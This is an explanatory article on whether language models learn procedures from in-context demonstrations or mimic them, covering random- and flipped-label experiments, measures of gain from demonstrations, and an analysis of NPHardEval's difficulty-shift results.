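# Do language models learn an algorithm from examples in the prompt, or copy the pattern of the solutions?

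## What would count as learning an algorithm from examples?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and this training sets the numbers called its weights. To answer a question, the model takes in the user's text, called the prompt, produces a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights don't change during this process, but the prompt can still change what the model is able to do. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example, a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends after "goodbye". A model that continues with "au revoir" has picked up the task of translating into French from two pairs, though the prompt never mentions translation.

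Researchers call it in-context learning when a model improves at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A demonstration is a solved example placed before the question. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. Researchers disagree about whether the model really learns anything in the process. The disagreement is easiest to make precise for problems that can be solved by a procedure, such as arithmetic, because we can state exactly what the model would have to learn.

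Demonstrations can show more or less of that procedure. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), Zhou, Nova and colleagues wrote out the same sums in several formats. An answer-only demonstration gives only 128 + 367 = 495. Worked demonstrations add the steps, in different formats. One splits up the second number, as in 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495. Another goes through the columns from the right and records the carry after each, so that after 8 and 7 the answer so far is 5 and the carry is 1. The longest prints an equation for everything, including the carry: 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, the last digit is 5, and (15 − 5)/10 = 1. A model that follows a worked demonstration writes its own steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

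An algorithm is a fixed list of steps that solves any problem of a given kind, whatever its size. In column addition, for example, you line up two numbers on the right and add the digits in the rightmost column. You write down the last digit of the total and carry 1 if the total is above 9. Then you move one column to the left and repeat, adding any carry, until no digits or carry remain. The same steps work for every instance (each particular sum), whether the numbers have three digits or three hundred.

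Zhou and colleagues reason that, because the algorithm's steps do not depend on the input, a model that carries them out properly should do as well on long instances as on short ones. They therefore treat length generalisation (solving instances longer than any in the demonstrations) as a good indication that the model has learned the algorithm. Most later tests rest on this inference. In *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, a blog post about the same work, Zhou and Sedghi (2023) make the stronger claim that high accuracy on longer sums demonstrates that the model has learned the algorithm. The more cautious wording is better, because a model can also pass that test without having learned anything from the prompt.

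### Three explanations of a right answer

Suppose a model reads three solved sums and gets a fourth one right. Perhaps it could add all along, and the examples only made clear that addition was what the user wanted. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and give it a strict form. Write x₁, x₂, … for the example inputs and y₁, y₂, … for their answers. A model that only recognises makes the same prediction from the two separate lists as it makes from the pairs:

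p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Examples can suggest a task regardless of which answer is paired with which input. Film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest the task of judging sentiment, even if someone has shuffled the labels.

A looser version of the idea lets the pairs count as evidence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, build on a line of theory in which the model behaves as if it had a list of tasks from its training, each task t with a prior weight π(t). Leaving aside any instruction and the new question itself, the weight of t after N demonstrations is proportional to

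π(t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t)

If the examples on average fit the right task better than its rivals, the rivals' share of the probability shrinks exponentially as the number of examples, N, grows. But a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains. On this account, the examples select among tasks the model learned in training, and the model can do a wholly new task only as a chain of familiar ones.

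A model may also get the fourth sum right by mimicry, which means reproducing the form or surface patterns of the shown solutions without applying the procedure that produced them. If the examples show only answers, the model might produce a number of about the right length with a plausible last digit. If they include the working, it might write three lines of column work because the examples had three lines. Mimicry can produce the right answer when the new question is close enough to an old one.

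In task learning, by contrast, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a mapping or procedure it did not have before. For an algorithm, that means inferring the steps from the examples and then running them on the new instance.

The explanations predict different results when the new question differs from the examples. A recogniser should do about as well as if the prompt had simply named the task, so the size of the examples should hardly matter, and it should fail on a newly invented operation. A mimic should do well on questions close to the examples and badly on questions far from them. *NPHardEval* (2023), a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles, uses this difference to separate mimicking from learning. A learner should handle instances of any size, apart from slips, which become more likely as the number of steps grows. It should also handle the invented operation, provided the examples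 show enough of it.

These are idealised categories, and a real model may mix them. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) tests a related distinction, between generalising by a rule and generalising by overall likeness to stored examples. The prompts gave nonsense labels to items described by a colour word and a shape word, and the language model's behaviour on new items was partly rule-based. Recognition and learning can also be hard to separate. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which seems to learn a new mapping may be tracing the pattern back to concepts from its training, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. There is some evidence that the distinction is more than verbal. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports separate attention heads, components that move information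 between positions in a text, for recognition and learning.

### More than one rule fits the examples

Even an ideal learner faces the difficulty that every set of examples fits more than one rule. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with 182 + 376. From the right, 2 + 6 carries nothing, 8 + 7 carries 1, and 1 + 3 plus the carry makes 5 and carries nothing. Anyone who knows addition sees the rule "carry when the total is above 9", but the example also fits "carry when exactly one of the two digits is odd" and "carry only from the second column from the right". Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model could conclude "carry when both digits are even". That rule doesn't fit the example, since 2 and 6 are both even and carry nothing, but their argument still holds with either of the other two.

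More examples help less than one might expect. The three sums that Zhou and colleagues used in their addition prompts were 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. From right to left, with carries included, the column totals are 15, 9 and 4 in the first sum, 9, 10, 10 and 10 in the second, and 7, 4, 9 and 7 in the third. The carries occur at the 15 and the three 10s, so the rule "carry when the total is a multiple of 5" fits all eleven columns. But that rule gives 62 for 47 + 25, instead of 72. An explicit equation for the carry, as in the longest of the formats above, rules out this rule and many other wrong ones.

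A finite set of examples cannot rule out all the other functions that fit them. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an argument about meaning in which the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", that equals plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, but 68 + 57 is 125 under plus and 5 under quus.

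Another short sum, such as 47 + 25, exposes the multiple-of-5 rule. Quus gives the same answers as addition on all small sums, which is the basic reason for asking questions outside the range of the examples. Even then, no finite test can settle the matter completely, because one can always define another quus that differs from addition only beyond the largest number tried.

The model's leanings from training must therefore tip it towards one rule. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured these leanings in two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every review labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested cases where the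 two rules gave different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews. Both versions mostly went by sentiment. On tasks that compare two passages, the original GPT-3 tended to rely more on shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied more on the meaning that the datasets' makers had intended.

Ambiguity of this kind also lowers accuracy in newer models. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out that Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", while adding Australia → Sydney leaves only "largest city". They tested the same problem on Alibaba's Qwen-235B with a task that pairs countries with sports. With two demonstrations, the model scored 42% when the examples fit only one rule and 27% when they were ambiguous. With eight, its score rose to 60% for the unambiguous examples and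 fell to 20% for the ambiguous ones.

A model should count as learning an algorithm if the examples, together with sensible assumptions about which rules are likely, lead it to a procedure that works on new instances. Requiring it to find the rule from the examples alone would be unreasonable, since nobody could. A model that answers wrongly may have missed the intended rule because it settled on another that fits every example it saw, which is different from copying the pattern of the solutions.

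A model can also give the right answer but state the wrong rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, showed models a few coloured grids before and after some change, then asked them to change a new grid in the same way and state the rule in words. When o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the one intended. For people the figure was about 7%, though roughly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to judge. In one puzzle the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed sorting the rarest colour codes and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid. When the puzzles came as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them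 but produced the right grid for only 29%. A model may not use the rule it states, but the output matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. So a single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the procedure behind it.

### The gain from demonstrations

What can serve as evidence is a pattern of accuracy across many questions. Let e be the difficulty of the demonstrations and q the difficulty of the questions, both measured in, say, digits or steps. When e and q differ and the task stays the same, there is a difficulty shift. Write A(e,q) for the model's accuracy on questions of difficulty q after demonstrations of difficulty e, and A₀(q) for its zero-shot accuracy on those same questions. The gain from the demonstrations is

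G(e,q) = A(e,q) − A₀(q)

A learner should show a positive gain that depends little on e. The table gives invented percentages for three imaginary models that add eight-digit numbers after demonstrations with three-digit or eight-digit numbers. The zero-shot prompt explicitly identifies the task as addition.

| Imaginary model | A₀(8) | A(3,8) | A(8,8) | G(3,8) | G(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
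| Learner | 20 | 74 | 78 | +54 | +58 |
| Mimic | 20 | 15 | 70 | −5 | +50 |
| Recogniser | 20 | 22 | 23 | +2 | +3 |

With eight-digit demonstrations, the learner and the mimic show similar gains over no examples (+58 and +50). Only the three-digit demonstrations distinguish them, because the learner keeps nearly all of its gain while the mimic does slightly worse than with no examples.

Subtracting zero-shot accuracy matters because long sums are harder for any learner. Suppose the invented learner also scores 60% on three-digit questions with no demonstrations and 95% after three-digit ones. The same demonstrations then help more on long questions, where accuracy rises 54 points (from 20% to 74%), than on short ones, where it rises 35. Comparing only the accuracies after demonstrations, 95% and 74%, would make this look like a failure to generalise. To see whether the difficulty of the demonstrations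 matters, one has to hold q fixed and vary e.

A small gain from demonstrations means little on an easy task, because a model that already scores 98% without them cannot gain more than two points. Demonstrations also show the format of the answer, so if the zero-shot outputs include many parse failures, where the scoring program finds no answer in the required form, part of the gain will come from better formatting. The demonstrations must also be hard enough to contain the whole procedure. Sums like 3 + 4 = 7 never show a carry, so a model's failure to add long numbers after seeing only those does not show that it missed something in the examples.

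The gain also depends on how clearly the zero-shot prompt states the task. If that prompt shows two numbers with an unfamiliar symbol between them, a recogniser that can add will still score close to zero. A few demonstrations of any size will then make it clear that the symbol means addition, so the recogniser's gain will be large and flat in e, like a learner's. A plain instruction in the zero-shot prompt removes this false gain. A stricter test uses an operation that cannot have appeared in the model's training data.

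## Do models use the answers shown in the examples?

The gain defined above measures how much demonstrations help, but not which part of them helps. One way to find out is to keep the example questions but corrupt their answers. Accuracy should fall sharply if the model learns a mapping from the question-answer pairs, and stay about the same if it only recognises the task.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* and found that accuracy hardly changed. Their result is good evidence that demonstrations can help without teaching a mapping from inputs to answers. It is much weaker evidence about what models can learn, and later studies found many cases in which wrong answers greatly reduce accuracy.

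### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues used 26 datasets. Sixteen were classification tasks, in which the model picks from a short list of labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful" for a tweet. The other ten were multiple choice. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to the original 2020 GPT-3 (about 175 billion).

They count these as 12 models because they ran each one in two ways, both of which show the model the demonstrations first. The direct method then picks the label y with the highest probability given the input x, written P(y | x). The channel method puts each label before the input and picks the label that gives the input the highest probability, P(x | y). Because their resources were limited, they ran GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of the datasets.

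Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either the true labels or labels picked at random from the task's list. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all set-ups. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so these prompts still contained some correct labels. Min and colleagues therefore tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification its performance fell by nearly 10%, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further to use demonstrations, kept 92% of its gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice.

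Adding more demonstrations after the first eight made little difference, whether the labels were correct or random. Conventional machine learning, by contrast, keeps improving with more labelled data. Min and colleagues suggest that a large set of examples is useful mainly for showing which inputs go with which labels, and that a model can learn everything else in the demonstrations from a few.

### What else the examples provide

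To find out what "everything else" includes, they changed one feature of the demonstrations at a time and tested MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of the datasets.

They first replaced the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method. They then restored the inputs and used random English words as labels. This lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. The difference makes sense because the model has to produce a label in the direct method but only has to read one in the channel method.

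The layout of the examples mattered too. Prompts that listed only inputs, or only labels, did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. But when the researchers paired random sentences with random labels from the right list, MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its gain in classification. Even a sentence about the weather followed by "positive" shows that a one-word label follows each text. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, reports a similar effect from leaving out labels. A Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

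The labels shown in the examples can have a very strong effect on a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small open models eight descriptions of cats and dogs, each labelled with one of five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". When asked about a description of a dog, the models put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to 12% or lower. A good learner might well do the same, because "always answer cat" fits every example in the prompt, but Liu treats this as a failure.

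Min and colleagues say that whether the models in their experiment learn anything depends on how learning is defined. If it means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples, their results suggest that the models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. If it also includes adapting to the kind of text, the list of labels and the layout, and becoming more accurate as a result, the models do learn. The narrow definition is close to task learning as defined above, and the broad one also covers task recognition. In the researchers' account, the models already associated favourable reviews with the word "positive", and the demonstrations made that knowledge easier to use.

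### When wrong labels do hurt

An average loss of a few points can hide large losses on particular tasks. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

A = β₀ + β₁s

Across 17 classification datasets with the direct method, the slope β₁ was 0.309. Each percentage point of wrong labels therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, and going from all true to all false labels lowered it by about 31. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value was on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy fell by about 80 points.

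Some of that loss may come from changing which label is most common. If most of the examples are harmless, flipping their labels makes "hateful" the most common answer in the prompt, and models tend to favour the most common answer. When prompts had equal numbers of each label, the average slope on such imbalanced datasets was 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX, so wrong labels still hurt performance.

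Kim, Yoo and colleagues also measured the share of the gain from demonstrations that random labels remove:

(A_true − A_random) / (A_true − A₀)

Suppose a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 70% with true labels and 66% with random ones. Random labels then remove 4 of the 20 points gained, or a fifth. Both the share lost and the slope tended to rise with the number of demonstrations. The slope fell with more detailed task descriptions in the prompt and with the channel method, which Min and colleagues had used for many of their results.

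A model can have a low slope because it is guessing, rather than because it already knew the task. Its accuracy then stays near chance whatever the labels. Kim, Yoo and colleagues found slopes below 0.1 mostly on tasks that the models could hardly do. Min and colleagues acknowledge that three of their direct set-ups did no better than guessing on many datasets, and they give those results less weight.

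In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models and the Falcon family on nine tasks, measuring probabilities as well as final answers. If a model's confidence in the right label drops from 95% to 60%, it still gets the question right, so its accuracy doesn't change. Where true labels made a model better than guessing, replacing them with random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. For the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, this happened on all nine tasks. On film reviews, its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, which in natural logarithms means the typical probability of the right label was about 1.7 times as high with true labels.

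They suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect partly because their study did not measure probabilities and partly because it used at most 16 demonstrations, while the harm grows with longer prompts. Larger models also react more strongly, and only one of the models in the earlier study had more than 20 billion weights. Some of the earlier scores may also have been too close to chance to fall much.

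These findings count against the strict form of task recognition, in which the pairing makes no difference. They are consistent with the looser form, in which the model uses the pairs as evidence. Random labels make that evidence noisier, so the model should become less certain, as Kossen and colleagues observed.

### Flipped and unrelated labels

Random labels contain no rule, so they cannot show whether a model would follow a new rule if the examples taught one consistently. Researchers can test this by flipping the labels, so that every favourable review is labelled "negative", or by replacing them with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The table shows what two extreme kinds of model would do on film reviews.

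| Labels in the demonstrations | Model that only recognises the task | Model that only learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| True | Right answers | Right answers |
| Random | Right answers | Guesses |
| Flipped | The usual labels | The flipped labels |
| Unrelated words | Guesses between the words | The word that matches the examples |

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested both changes, with 16 demonstrations per label. The flipped test was scored against the true labels, so a model that fully follows the flip should score close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (2022) fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the examples most of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing, which fits what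 Min and colleagues had found with it.

Large models also did well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", while small models lost much more accuracy. Training to follow instructions made Google's PaLM models better at using unrelated labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

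Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and unrelated labels to measure learning. They tested GPT-3 and two families of models from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3, which has 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above guessing. For the unrelated labels, they used numbers and reassigned them for every prompt, so that the models couldn't rely on meanings learned in training. With these labels, accuracy rose with model size and, in large models, with the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with the true labels.

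GPT-3 could learn numbered labels but could not follow flipped ones. These results are consistent because a flipped label conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning, while a number has little prior meaning. Wei and colleagues likewise found that unrelated labels were easier for models than flipped ones.

The different trends are good evidence that recognition and learning are separate abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, add that the two compete during training. However, random labels may mislead a large model that tries to learn from them, in which case its score understates how well it recognises the task.

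"Learning" also means something modest here. A model that has read many reviews can already tell praise from complaint, and all that remains is to find out which is 0 and which is 1. There are only two ways to assign two labels, so once the model has picked the right distinction, a single clear example is enough. Two experiments asked for more than new names for a familiar distinction:

- Kossen and colleagues used private messages between two of the paper's authors, and asked LLaMA-2 models which of the two had written each one. The models cannot have learned these people's writing styles in training, but they did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones.
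- Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 numbers with one of two labels. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above a threshold, and the prompt revealed neither the weights nor the threshold. The largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, beat guessing by 19%, and smaller versions by no more than 9%.

So large models could at least partly learn a relation that was new to them. Neither experiment shows that they inferred a rule, because a model can do better than chance on both by giving the label of the examples that look most similar to the new input.

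### Tests on newer models

Recent replications also give mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on examples with flipped labels. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight true examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot override the meaning of a label, and reports an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. The accuracy figures are more informative. With flipped examples, about half of Llama's answers followed the flip, as they would if it were guessing, so the examples cancelled the usual meaning of the labels without replacing it.

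One of the other tasks gave a result much like that of Min and colleagues. When the same model classified pairs of questions as duplicates or not, it scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with true labels and 71.6% with labels that were all wrong. The score with no examples is below chance, so the examples may mostly have corrected a bias towards one answer.

Whether a model follows flipped labels seems to depend on the task as well as the model's size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models in the study, including some with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of the text in the prompt. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), demonstrations alone worked very badly with flipped labels when the task was to decide whether a series of steps leads back to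 the starting point.

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that wrong labels do more harm when the examples resemble the question. Many current systems choose such examples by searching a large pool for the closest matches. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial models that sort text into categories, including one built on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Bodner gave 30% of the pool wrong labels that were easy to confuse with the right ones. One model lost 7.0 points and six others lost 12.6 on average, with four of the six scoring lower than they had with no examples. Deleting examples reduced the first model's score by about 13 points less than mislabeling them did, so the wrong labels misled the model as well as depriving it of information.

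Current models use the labels shown in the examples, but they may use them in a very simple way. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama-3.3-70B (2024), sort political texts into categories. For reports of violence in Pakistan, they swapped the written definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism". With the old labels still on the examples, Llama scored 0.39 out of 1 under the new definitions. When the researchers changed the example labels to match, its score rose to 0.79.

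They then replaced the language model with a rule that picks the most common label among the closest examples. On the two tasks where examples helped most, this rule produced 74–93% of the improvement that Mistral gained from the examples. The language models beat the rule mainly when the closest examples had conflicting labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a similar process inside three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. When the labels were arbitrary, attention heads matched the new sentence to the examples of the same class and copied their label.

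### How far the result reaches

If a model labels film reviews correctly after seeing random labels, that doesn't show it is unable to learn a new task from correct examples. It can already judge sentiment, so ignoring labels that make no sense is reasonable. Similarly, someone who can add and sees 12 + 5 = 19 and 30 + 4 = 31 will probably assume the examples contain mistakes and answer 27 for 21 + 6, even if they could learn a new operation from correct examples.

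Min and colleagues went a little further, suggesting that in-context learning may not work on tasks whose mapping the model did not learn in training. The experiments with private messages and weighted sums are evidence against a general version of that claim. Min and colleagues themselves thought models might rely more on true labels in artificial tasks with simpler inputs, and reported a loss of nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news.

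They also did not test open-ended generation, where the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. They suspected that correct answers would matter little there too, but a fair test is harder to build because the wrong answers must still look like plausible answers to the task. Otherwise, the experiment changes the kind of output shown in the examples as well as which output is paired with each input.

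In classification, the right label has usually appeared in the prompt already, so a model can succeed by copying the label of a similar example. In arithmetic, the answer to a new sum usually isn't in the prompt, and copying the answer to the most similar sum would nearly always be wrong. The model has to work out the digits by some procedure, which it could have learned in training or from the examples.

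## What happens when the examples are easier or harder than the question?

Corrupted answers can show whether a model uses its examples. Testing whether it can take a procedure from a small problem and run it on a large one requires correct examples of varying size. *NPHardEval* tested twelve models from 2023 this way, using examples up to five levels easier or harder than the question. It concluded that closed models such as GPT-4 Turbo learn from examples while open models tend to mimic them, but its scores support both claims only weakly.

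### Two puzzles at ten levels

The benchmark has 900 questions from nine algorithmic tasks, each with ten levels of difficulty. For the experiment with examples, the researchers chose two tasks that have fast, well-known algorithms.

In sorted array search, the model gets a list of numbers and a target, and has to find the target's position in the sorted list. If the list is 14, 3, 9 and the target is 9, the sorted list is 3, 9, 14 and the target comes second. Lists have three numbers at level 1 and twelve at level 10.

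The other task is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning "cef" into "ccb" takes two substitutions. The two strings always have the same length, which rises from three letters at level 1 to twelve at level 10, while the alphabet grows from 6 letters to 24. The standard algorithm fills in a grid. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of string a and the first j letters of string b, then

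D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the i-th letter of a equals the j-th letter of b, and 1 otherwise. Apart from its first row and column, the grid has 9 cells for three-letter strings and 144 for twelve-letter strings, so the work grows much faster than the strings do.

Each few-shot prompt contained five solved examples, all from the same level as the question or all from one to five levels below or above it. That makes eleven kinds of prompt, which the researchers compared with a zero-shot prompt. They gave harder questions more weight. If Aᵢ is the accuracy at level i, the score is

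(1 × A₁ + 2 × A₂ + … + 10 × A₁₀) / 55

so a perfect model scores 1. They also counted parse failures, allowing up to ten tries per question.

The researchers set out three hypotheses:

- A model that generalises well should improve by a similar amount whatever the level of the examples.
- A model that can use only some kinds of example, such as those at least as hard as the question, is applying patterns and has not acquired the skill.
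- A model that can use only examples of the same level as the question is replicating the process it was shown.

All three are about improvement over the zero-shot score, but *NPHardEval* bases its verdict mainly on how much the scores varied between prompts. The scores of the five closed models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Claude Instant and PaLM 2) varied little, which the paper treats as a sign of learning. Among the seven open models, Yi-34b and Mistral-7b generally did well with harder examples and badly with easier ones, and none learned consistently from both. The version published in 2024 no longer addresses whether models learn or mimic, and says only that the results may indicate a limit in how well open models acquire skills from examples.

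### What the examples contained

How to read these results depends partly on whether the examples showed any working. The 2024 version of *NPHardEval* says that GPT-4 generated the examples for the few-shot prompts. The zero-shot prompts ask for brief reasoning and then a final answer, so if GPT-4 followed the same format, the examples probably showed working. The paper's remark that the benchmark has no annotated chains of thought is about the question-answer pairs in a separate fine-tuning experiment.

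Some of the examples may also have been wrong. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.536 on edit distance without examples, so unless the researchers removed its mistakes, many of the edit-distance examples had incorrect answers. Harder examples would also contain more mistakes, so the examples' difficulty and correctness would have changed together.

### Flat scores without learning

The tables give scores for some of the models, with the percentage of parse failures in brackets. "5 easier" means the examples came from five levels below the question.

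**Sorted array search**

| Model | No examples | 5 easier | 1 easier | Same level | 1 harder | 5 harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.000 (0) | 0.978 (0) | 0.987 (0) | 0.984 (0) | 0.991 (0) | 1.000 (0) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.942 (0) | 0.920 (2) | 0.896 (2) | 0.846 (2) | 0.878 (2) | 0.844 (4) |
| Claude Instant | 0.442 (40) | 0.735 (0) | 0.589 (0) | 0.651 (0) | 0.696 (1) | 0.602 (0) |
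| Yi-34b | 0.620 (33) | 0.065 (94) | 0.048 (91) | 0.598 (30) | 0.593 (29) | 0.167 (68) |
| Mistral-7b | 0.149 (7) | 0.043 (48) | 0.085 (62) | 0.413 (38) | 0.386 (42) | 0.356 (44) |
| MPT-30b | 0.000 (100) | 0.165 (16) | 0.157 (8) | 0.258 (4) | 0.233 (6) | 0.202 (5) |

**Edit distance**

| Model | No examples | 5 easier | 1 easier | Same level | 1 harder | 5 harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.536 (0) | 0.387 (0) | 0.485 (0) | 0.518 (0) | 0.535 (0) | 0.531 (0) |
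| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.318 (0) | 0.417 (0) | 0.513 (0) | 0.564 (0) | 0.535 (0) | 0.449 (0) |
| Yi-34b | 0.166 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.135 (0) | 0.282 (0) | 0.089 (0) | 0.271 (0) |
| Phi-2 | 0.009 (0) | 0.210 (54) | 0.348 (17) | 0.320 (13) | 0.115 (10) | 0.015 (0) |

GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on array search without any examples, so the flat score it kept when given examples cannot show learning. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), a study of how to choose examples, reports a similar ceiling on easy film reviews, where models without examples reached about 99% of their performance with them.

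Similar scores with easier and harder examples are evidence of learning only if the examples help in the first place, because a model that doesn't use its examples will also score about the same whatever their difficulty. On edit distance, GPT-4 Turbo had plenty of room to improve, but it scored 0.536 without examples and 0.518 with examples as difficult as the question. Its best score with any kind of example was 0.556. On array search, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with every kind of example than with none.

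The edit distance results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model with the clearest gain, are better evidence. Its score rose from 0.318 to 0.564 with same-level examples, and it had no parse failures in either case. It was also sensitive to the examples' difficulty, scoring only 0.367 when they were four levels easier than the question.

Some of the other gains came from formatting. MPT-30b never gave a readable answer to the array questions without examples, but almost always did with them. Its score rose whatever the level of the examples, as the first hypothesis requires, but it mostly learned how to write down an answer. Claude Instant's parse failures fell from 40% to zero with examples. Its score on the answers the program could read was roughly 0.7 without examples, about the same as its score with them.

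### When easier examples lowered the score

Yi-34b's score on array search fell from 0.598 with same-level examples to 0.048 with examples only one level easier. Its parse failures rose from 30% to 91%, so the program could read only 8 of its 90 answers. The low score is therefore almost no evidence of whether Yi-34b could still find the right position. The model also did slightly better with no examples (0.620) than with same-level ones, whereas a model that copies the pattern of the solutions should do better with examples that closely resemble the question.

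Yi-34b had no parse failures on edit distance, so they don't explain its results. Its score fell from 0.282 with same-level examples to 0.135 with slightly easier ones and to zero with those four or five levels easier. But it also fell to 0.089 with examples one level harder, though it was 0.271 with examples five levels harder. The drop at one level harder doesn't fit a model that can use any example at least as hard as the question.

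Mistral-7b on array search fits that description better. It scored 0.149 without examples, 0.413 with same-level examples and 0.356 with much harder ones, but only 0.085 with examples one level easier. Parse failures also rose, from 38% to 62%, but they cannot explain the whole drop, because the score among readable answers fell from roughly two-thirds to less than a quarter.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had the opposite pattern on edit distance. It did best with same-level and slightly easier examples, and much harder ones hardly helped. *NPHardEval* mentions Phi-2's predecessor, Phi-1.5, as a similar exception. One possible reason is that a weak model cannot use a long solution. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) proposes that worked examples help most when the model can follow their reasoning, and that a higher-quality example may be less useful if its style or procedure doesn't suit the model.

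### Different questions in different rows

Judging from the published failure rates, the prompts with easier examples seem to have covered fewer questions. Yi-34b's failure rate on array search is 0.917 with examples four levels easier, which matches 55 out of 60 but can't come from 100 questions. The rate is 0.940 with examples five levels easier, which could be 47 out of 50, and 0.911 with examples one level easier, or 82 out of 90. These smaller totals make sense because there is no level below level 1, so only questions from levels 6 to 10 can have examples five levels easier.

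If that is right, the score for much easier examples comes only from the harder half of the test. GPT-4 Turbo's score on edit distance was 0.518 with same-level examples and 0.387 with examples five levels easier. Levels 1 to 5 carry 15/55 of the weight. Suppose the model solved every question at those levels when it had same-level examples. Its score on levels 6 to 10 alone would then have been

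(0.518 − 15/55) / (40/55) ≈ 0.34

The missing easy questions could therefore explain the entire drop.

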